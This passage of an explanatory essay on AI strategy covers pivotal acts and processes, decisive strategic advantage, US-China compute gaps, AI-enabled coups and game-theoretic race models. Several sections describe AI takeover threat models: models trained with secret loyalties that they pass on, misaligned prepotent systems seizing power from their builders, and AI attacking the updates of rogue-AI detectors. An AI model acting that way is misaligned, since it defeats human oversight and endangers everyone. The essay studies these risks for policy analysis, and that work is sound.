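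A second commenter described a trade-off between technical and political skill. A person who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and a leader who already controlled the world would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a group with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this description. On this view, a pivotal act is the plan of people who expect to have great technical power and almost no political influence.

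The evidence since 2022 slightly favours Critch. About a year after the post, a critic of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* conceded that events had counted against their earlier comment. Governments still hadn't banned research into stronger AI, and no ban was in prospect, but they had moved slightly closer to one. In 2026, OpenAI demonstrated and announced Astra's hacking abilities before launch, much as Critch had recommended, and company leaders proposed limits on their own work. However, Critch's argument requires somebody to eventually enforce such limits, and these were only proposals.

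### Spreading the work over many institutions

In his second post, Critch offered an alternative, the pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet far more secure and use a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

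Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must align a very powerful system, but Critch concludes that no single group should try to bring about the whole change. He thinks a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece, and easier because it would not keep alarming everyone. He does not predict that humanity will manage it.

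Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included using drones to kill political leaders who resisted. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary".

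Other commenters examined the engineering. A security specialist argued that parts of such a network could be made very hard to hack, for example with computers that run only fixed software and accept only encrypted messages. But nobody had defined what evidence of a rogue AI would look like, and a false alarm could mean firing a weapon into China or Russia. Another commenter saw only four possibilities:

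- If the detectors are inaccurate and quick to fire, they shut down ordinary computers.
- If they are inaccurate and slow to fire, rogue AI slips past them.
- If they are accurate but never updated, their designers must have solved the problem once and for all.
- If they are accurate because somebody keeps updating them, the AI can attack the updates.

These objections are serious, but most also apply to a pivotal act that relies on finding dangerous AI. A company acting alone would have the same trouble telling a rogue system from an ordinary one, and it would have no authority in the countries where it fired. Yudkowsky is right that a process can be coercive too, but it can at least include the consent of the countries that join, and it gives each of them a chance to object before the system is complete.

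Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the discussion of processes but disliked seeing people treat pivotal acts as shameful. In the discussion under Critch's second post, he suggested using AGI to build fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene in the dangerous ones without destroying everyone's hardware. He feared that flaws would be hard to spot in plans with many steps and participants, and that committees would slow down the most careful project just when it was building and aligning its AGI.

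He also noted that "safer" can mean either that an actor causes less harm itself or that less harm occurs overall. During the early pandemic, American regulators blocked many COVID-19 tests. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but its refusal may make the world more likely to end.

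The comparison works only if disaster is likely without the act. Another commenter argued that people who expect doom by default favour drastic gambles, and people who are somewhat more optimistic do not. Bensinger rejected the word "gamble" and compared a pivotal act to the one key that fits a lock. But the commenter's point about odds still holds, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has no reason to attempt an act with a 20% chance of causing it. Bensinger gave processes about a 2–5% chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved at all. The commenter gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance of being the solution.

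The commenters also disagreed about whether to look for a single decisive act. A critic of the whole concept compared AI to a nuclear power station. Firefighters may save a station in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection that keep one failure from causing another. The reply was that AGI is new, and that a rule drawn from other complex systems cannot show whether AGI is an exception. That is true, but being new does not make AGI an exception.

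### What MIRI did next

When Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000, they wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that it would also be more moral. They abandoned that assumption by about 2003. By 2017 MIRI was recommending that a careful group build a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to end the period in which AGI might cause extinction. MIRI hoped that limiting its abilities would make it easier to align. In 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed.

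MIRI now argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to a very long halt. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent that outcome.

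MIRI still expects dangerous AI to spread and still believes a careless developer could kill everyone, but it now thinks aligning a powerful system is harder than persuading governments. Its new plan is close to a pivotal process, since many countries would have to carry it out. The legal and technical "off switch" it wants governments to prepare resembles Critch's emergency shutdown. MIRI considers success unlikely, but thinks every other plan it knows of is even less likely to work.

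### Does any company plan a pivotal act?

In 2022 Critch wrote that he was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. The later statements by their leaders do not contain such a plan either, and Amodei rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI first. This is weak evidence that the companies have no such plan, because a company that planned to disable its rivals would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

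The companies plan to use AI to defend against other AI. A commenter on Critch's first post proposed one such strategy, in which the leading group could use a safe AGI to protect people from attacks, for instance by developing vaccines against new viruses. The group could also promise to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, and it could help rivals reach compromises. It would leave peaceful projects alone.

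Such defence is milder than a pivotal act because it responds to attacks without stopping others from building AI. By Arbital's definition, most of it isn't pivotal. But it works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, and the commenter admitted that a careful project might spend so much time on safety that less careful ones overtake it. If Yudkowsky's second premise is right and one careless developer is enough to kill everyone, a defence that leaves other projects running would have to succeed every time.

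A system built for defence can also be used to attack. A model that can break into a hardened operating system, as Astra did in tests, can find flaws for a company to repair or destroy a competitor's data. Rivals who know only what the model can do have to guess how the company intends to use it. To reassure them, the company could let outsiders inspect how it uses the model and leave decisions about shutting down other people's systems to public authorities.

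### The premise that matters most

Critch and Yudkowsky both expect dangerous AI to spread and think one careless developer could kill everyone. The argument for a pivotal act therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, that people cannot stop careless developers without advanced AI. If governments can stop them without it, the first careful group does not need to act alone.

Governments would disprove this premise if they stopped a frontier project because of demonstrated danger, before a catastrophe, and could verify that it stayed stopped. They would have to do this in rival countries as well as friendly ones, and keep doing it as training became cheaper, since Yudkowsky expects ever weaker groups to become able to build AGI. A limit on only today's largest companies would refute just part of his claim. If governments saw repeated clear demonstrations of danger and still took no binding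 action, his pessimism would look justified.

Even then, a pivotal act would make sense only if the careful group's own system were less likely to kill everyone than the systems it was meant to stop. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which suggests that no company could show today that its system meets this condition.

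## Would the first to build it gain lasting power over everyone else?

Many people who want to be the first to build powerful AI expect it to give them what Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. He defined this as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". The holder would have to be able to overcome all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, so a strong army or a rich economy would not be enough.

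Bostrom thought the outcome depended mainly on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition took days, the leader would finish before a runner-up a few months behind had started. If it took decades, several projects would be making the transition at the same time. If it took months or years, either could happen.

Some argue that a lead would become domination because the leader would use AI to speed up its own AI research, widening its lead. It would then turn its better AI into military, cyber and economic superiority, and use that to keep others from catching up. But all of this takes time, and rivals can act in the meantime.

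### How large are the leads now?

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser until 2025, put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated in November that the lead was six to nine months.

The gap in compute, the supply of chips for training and running AI models, is much wider. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much as China. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

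Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted cooling units in satellite images of the Huawei campus and estimated that it could hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The estimate is rough, but even the top of their range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

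Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It separately calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The gap between the leading American companies is harder to measure in months, partly because they test their newest models privately before release. It may be no longer than the delay from an ordinary setback. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

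### Does a lead grow by itself?

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He suggests that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. At that rate, a six-month lead would grow to a year after about seven months and to two years after about twenty, measured by how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current position at its own speed.

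Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes the same process. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models increasingly do the research themselves. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

So far, though, a very large advantage in compute has produced a lead of only a few months. Anthropic blames the small lead on smuggled chips and distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the output of a competitor's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement would widen the lead. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

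The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a different explanation in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They point out that returns to extra data and computing power may diminish, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. If so, stricter enforcement would help less. They accept that AI that finds better algorithms could outweigh this effect, unless those discoveries also become harder to make.

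A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects a company against a determined attack by a powerful state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach level four or five within a few months. AI can also help defenders. Using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

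Even a successful theft would not remove the whole advantage, because the thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. A country with a ninth of the leading country's compute could run only about a ninth as many copies, though each would be equally capable. The leading country would have a large advantage in war or business, but it would not dominate the world.

### From better AI to domination

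Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI capability is decisive. If the levels were numbered, an army with level-30 AI might easily defeat one with level-15 AI but still be unable to dominate one with level-29 AI. To dominate its rivals, the leader must therefore be far enough ahead and stay there long enough to use its lead.

How long that takes depends on the kind of superiority. Anthropic expects a government to field new abilities in hacking, targeting or coordinating drone swarms within weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubted that AI would quickly bring military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, such as drones, which take time to manufacture. Both views can be right, since hacking needs mostly software.

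Economic superiority takes even longer to gain. If the leader's economy grew by 20% a year and its rival's by 5%, the leader would need about five years to double its size relative to the rival. AI would have to raise the leader's growth far above 20% for a lead of one or two years to be decisive.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to lasting power over everyone else. A country that can still destroy the leader's cities is not fully at the leader's mercy, however poor or backward it has become. AI might help the leader find rivals' submarines and mobile missiles and destroy them in a first strike. But rivals who merely suspected this would have reason to put their forces on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

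The leader must also stop others from catching up later. It can begin by denying them chips, as the United States already does, but it has to keep denying them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs, so the leader would eventually have to inspect or disable foreign projects, much as in a pivotal act.

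Rivals would probably act before the leader's advantage became decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country that fears permanent subordination to consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. It would have the strongest reason to attack shortly before the leader became invulnerable. If a lead took two years to become decisive, other countries would have that long to respond.

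### A coalition of democracies

Some people want a decisive lead to reorder the world. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them, and build quickly. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

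This plan requires less than world domination, but the coalition must be strong enough that resistance looks hopeless. Its adversaries must also believe that it will keep its promises once they can no longer resist. Otherwise, the offer gives them little reason to hold back while they are still strong.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would harm even the United States, because nobody knows how to control AGI and all sides lose if any side finishes the race. Current Affairs called the strategy's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". This objection matters because a coalition with lasting superiority would also have power over countries that had done nothing to threaten it.

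Amodei has since become more worried about the democracies themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) doubted whether human institutions were mature enough for the power AI would give them. He wrote, as quoted by Futurism, that taking time to build AI carefully was "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. He added that democracies needed these tools to counter autocracies but could also turn them on their own citizens. He drew absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

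By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He still wants the United States to keep its lead, but no longer recommends building as fast as possible to do so. Others still stress speed. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead".

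### The case against racing for the advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is generally in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. A country races, in their sense, if the wish to reach AGI before others is the main driver of its AI policy. They begin by granting four assumptions that people who favour racing usually make:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
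- A nation's security depends on who that is.
- Other countries are racing too, or soon will be.

Even then, they argue, the winner faces several largely independent catastrophes, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AGI could take over. A small group could misuse AGI that obeys it. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions could add up until societies collapse. People could also gradually hand over control to AI systems because competition rewards it. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take time and public debate, whereas a race encourages secrecy.

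Racing also makes safety research less useful. Discovering that a model is dangerous helps only if its developer can then stop, which is hard in a race. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then withdraw two of the concessions. For the reasons already given, they doubt that being first guarantees a decisive advantage. They also doubt that rivals are bound to race. In 2025 governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A country that races because it fears its rivals will do so could therefore start the race itself. They prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties, and are undecided about threats to sabotage dangerous projects.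 They think each side does best when both hold back, provided each expects the other to do so.

Some of their evidence is out of date. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now tend to keep their best models private. But Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Chinese companies may still pursue it, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company does.

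The strongest reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is about compute. Small leads may have been easy to erase when people did most of the research. Once AI does it, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and may advance faster than rivals can copy its work. Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead makes caution easier, since companies and governments with rivals close behind feel pressure to skip safety measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

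If this reply is right, however, it supports protecting a lead more than hurrying. Parrack calculates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable Chinese one could match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Anthropic itself expects a continuing contest with no finish line. In such a contest, the country in second place can still catch up, so coming second is less frightening.

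### Seizing power from inside

A group could also use AI to take over its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that people who seize power have always needed help. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but if AI systems replace enough of them, a very small group or even one person might no longer need their consent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could train secret loyalties into models that appear to serve everyone. Those models could pass the loyalties on to the models they help build, and a government that didn't know about the loyalties might put such models in charge of weapons. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable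 models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design new weapons.

These plots need different kinds of lead. Keeping the best models private works only while the group is ahead of everyone who might resist it. A plot to build a secret loyalty into a model requires access to its training and enough customers who trust the model, but no lead over foreign rivals. A president who replaces the army with obedient machines could buy them from a company that also supplies other countries.

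A coup in a leading country would also give its organisers whatever advantage that country had over the rest of the world. This is a serious problem for the entente, because the more its members rely on AI for their defence, the fewer people a plotter has to win over. Amodei sees a similar danger in autonomous weapons, which could leave too few "fingers on the button".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful models. These measures would have to be in place before anyone attempted a takeover, since the people running the project may be the ones who benefit from the lack of checks.

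### The builder's hold on the system

A decisive strategic advantage belongs to people, but nobody, including the builder, can stop a prepotent system. The builder therefore holds power only as long as the system stays aligned. A system with an off switch isn't prepotent, and its builder's power passes to anyone who captures the switch.

If a prepotent system disobeys its builder, the builder has nothing stronger to send against it. People who attempt a coup with AI face this problem early. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Misaligned systems could then very easily take power for themselves.

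The builder would also keep its power only as long as the system stayed aligned. If a system has a 99% chance of staying aligned each year, its chance of staying aligned for a whole century is about 37% (0.99^100). The yearly risk might fall as the system learned to keep its own goals stable, but if it didn't, the builder could not rely on being able to stop the system for repairs.

A sudden intelligence explosion offers the best chance of a lead too large for rivals to close, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it also raises the risk that nobody controls the result. Slower progress gives the builder time to check the system, but also gives rivals time to copy or attack it. Amodei would like an extra year or two for safety research, but the American lead is six to nine months. A country that took that extra time could lose its lead unless its larger supply of chips kept it ahead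 or its rivals also slowed down.

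## When does it make sense to race towards a system that could kill everyone?

Whether to hold back from building prepotent AI depends partly on what rivals will do. A country that holds back while its rival builds may lose its independence, and its people may still die if the rival's system goes wrong. But if the rival would have held back too, racing endangers everyone for little gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show which risk should carry more weight. Researchers who have modelled AI races disagree about this, mostly because they start from different assumptions. A small example with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most.

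### A race between two builders

Two players, A and B, each decide whether to build a prepotent system, and neither knows what the other will choose. A values its own safe win at 1 and a catastrophe that kills everyone at 0. If B wins safely, A values the result at 0.2. If neither builds, A values the result at 0.9, because the world misses the system's benefits. B's values mirror A's.

A values the world without the system at 0.9, so it would accept a risk of extinction of up to 10% to get the system. It values B's victory at 0.2, so it would rather take a gamble with a 75% chance of killing everyone than let B win safely. Few people would state this preference outright, but it follows from treating a rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

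If one player builds alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If both race, they take less care, so the chance is 30%, and each is equally likely to finish first. A can then work out what each combination of choices is worth:

- If both race, there is a 70% chance of a safe outcome, which is worth either 1 or 0.2 to A, or 0.6 on average. The race is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- If A holds back and B builds, A gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
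- If A builds alone, A gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- If neither builds, A gets 0.9.

A gains 0.1 by holding back if B does too, but loses 0.26 by holding back if B races. If p is the chance that B holds back, A should hold back only if 0.1p is greater than 0.26(1 − p), which means that p must be above 72%. So A should race unless it is fairly sure that B will hold back, even though A prefers a world where neither builds to every outcome except a guaranteed safe win, which isn't available.

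This is a trust dilemma, which economists also call a stag hunt. Each player wants to do what the other does, so the game can settle with both holding back or both racing. Two players who distrust each other will race and accept a 30% risk of extinction that neither wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival.

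### Small changes that reverse the answer

Changing one number at a time can make A more willing to trust B, or make trust irrelevant.

| Change to the example | How likely B must be to hold back before A should | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Trust dilemma |
| Risks of 40% (one builder) and 50% (two) | 37.5% | Trust dilemma |
| B's safe win is worth 0.8 to A | A should always hold back | No dilemma |
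| A world where neither builds is worth 0.7 | A should always race | Prisoner's dilemma |

Higher risks make racing less attractive to A whatever B does. If B holds back, building alone is now worth only 0.6 to A, so A gains 0.3 by holding back too. If B races, racing is worth 0.30 to A, so A loses only 0.18 by holding back.

If A minds B's victory less, valuing it at 0.8, then holding back is slightly better than racing even when B builds. Holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and racing is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Holding back is better only because A's withdrawal lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. If A values B's victory at less than about 0.78, racing is better.

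If a world without the system is worth only 0.7, A would rather build alone, for 0.8, than hold back along with B. Both players then race and get 0.42 each, less than the 0.7 they would each get if neither raced. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because A would race even if it were sure B wouldn't. The players need an agreement with penalties, or something that makes the world without the system more attractive.

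Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose something of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want researchers to develop a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. They think global coordination is the only solution to races like this one, and that countries would find it easier to coordinate if they could get many of the benefits of AI safely. In the example, a Scientist AI that raised the value of not building from 0.7 to 0.9 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, though the players would still have to trust each other.

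### How careful are builders who race?

The risks in the example are fixed in advance, but real builders can choose how much care to take. Critch and Krueger note that even teams that understand the alignment problem might divert resources from safety to beat a competitor. They think such races make a team more likely to overestimate how well its system is aligned, which is the central danger in deliberate development.

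*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to win the race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. In the two-player example, where B's victory is worth 0.2 to A, e would be 0.8.

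Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

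Armstrong and his co-authors derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When capability varies over a range twice as wide as safety (μ = 2), their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
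| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team's capability is public. The leading team then always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. It can take full precautions when its lead is large, but it cuts them when a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from any particular cut in precautions.

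The pattern has exceptions. A race with public information can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capability, if capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

Later work supports the worry that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. On this reasoning, the founding of OpenAI made the race more dangerous unless the company's own caution offset the effect.

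Armstrong and colleagues did not give the teams in their model the option of staying out of the race. The model can therefore show how recklessly teams race, but not whether they should race at all.

### Is the real race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view and reject it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the view is wrong even if the racers' assumptions are right. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that countries are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

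Katzke and Futerman conclude that a leading country faces a dilemma, because its rival will keep up if spies can steal the leader's results and may attack if they can't.

The leader could escape this choice in only three ways. Its rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

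If the system would give its owner a decisive advantage, the dangers of losing control of it and of a coup at home are also greater, because a system that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's army.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so.

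That low threshold comes from the payoffs they chose. They say their conclusion holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. The type of game does stay the same, but a mild preference requires much more trust. In the two-player example, where A values mutual restraint at 0.9 and building alone at 0.8, the threshold is 72%.

They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. For holding back to be the better choice, an agreement would have to make the United States confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

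A country can also make its restraint conditional on the other's. If A binds itself to hold back as long as B does, and B believes it, B no longer has to fear that A will race while B waits. A public promise is a weak way to do this, since a country that breaks one loses only some credibility.

### Why a worse catastrophe might deter nobody

One might expect that if the possible disaster is bad enough, nobody will risk it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when the disaster hits everyone equally. A player deciding whether to deploy an AGI before its rival compares leading with following. Let V be the value of the system, π the chance that it is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of building, and S the share of the benefits that goes to whoever comes second. The two payoffs are:

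- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether or not a player leads, so it cancels out of the comparison and the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. A player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π). But leading is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players race even though they expect to lose by it.

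Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, building costs 1 and the system is worth 3. If a catastrophe costs 10, the leader can expect −0.6 and the follower −2. If it costs 100, the leader can expect −18.6 and the follower −20. Leading is better by 1.4 in both cases, so the player races either way.

According to Tan's abstract, higher catastrophic risk enlarges the conditions under which rational players deploy at a loss. In this example, the players deploy at any value above 1.25, however bad the catastrophe would be, but a worse catastrophe raises the value the system must have for deployment to make sense from 3.75 to 26.25. A greater *probability* of catastrophe does deter them a little, because it makes the prize less likely. If the chance of alignment falls from 80% to 40%, the value at which they deploy doubles to 2.5.

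Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, as long as its rival also fears retaliation. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason each country has to wait. Tan assumes that waiting offers no such protection when a rival is building AGI.

The cancellation is no longer exact when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading then brings an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D, the harm from a catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being aligned. Suppose a company thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. If D is 5, the company will deploy at half the value it would otherwise require. If D is 10, it will deploy even a worthless system, purely to forestall its rival. Greater fear of extinction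 is therefore a reason to hurry for builders who believe "better us than them". By the same formula, a builder who thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to wait.

Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. The disaster would convince people that D is large, but D cancels out, and players who trust themselves more than they trust their rivals would speed up. Tan thinks the payoffs have to change, either by making players liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the benefits. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10 in the example above, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the benefits would be enough to stop the players from deploying before it was in their joint interest. If they split the benefits equally, neither would gain anything by being first.

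### Does holding back make anyone safer?

Tan's result depends on the assumptions that somebody will deploy and that the danger is the same whoever does. The two-player example gives the same result if the risk, r, is the same whether one player builds or both do. Against a rival who races, racing is worth 0.6 × (1 − r) to A and holding back is worth 0.2 × (1 − r), so racing is better for A unless death is certain.

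Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, make the opposite assumption and conclude that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. They were answering critics of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The critics said any country that stopped would give its rival the advantage. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the institute.

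In their model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses is slower and less likely to win, but if it wins, its system is perfectly safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so W is the winner's advantage over the loser. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors, they allow a catastrophe to be far worse than a rival's victory.

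Let P be a country's chance of winning if both behave alike, and σ the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If its rival pauses, a country should also pause when C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1, where B = 0.15/σ is the advantage gained by racing. A similar formula applies if its rival races. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1), the formulas give three ranges:

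- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

On the scale of the two-player example, a country would pause with its rival if it valued the rival's safe win at 0.61 or more, and would pause alone at 0.90 or more. A, who values B's win at 0.2, would race. Disagreement about racing is therefore largely about how much worse extinction is than defeat. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome.

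Unequal countries can make different choices. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the country behind races. The leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the other country's best chance of winning is to gamble.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that pauses can still win, and that its system would then carry no risk. This makes a pause look better than it would if restraint meant giving up on superintelligence. Tan assumes that restraint achieves nothing, which makes it look worse. How much restraint helps depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from haste, the remaining builder can slow down once its rival withdraws, and everyone is safer. If nobody knows how to align such a system at any speed, one rival withdrawing makes little difference.

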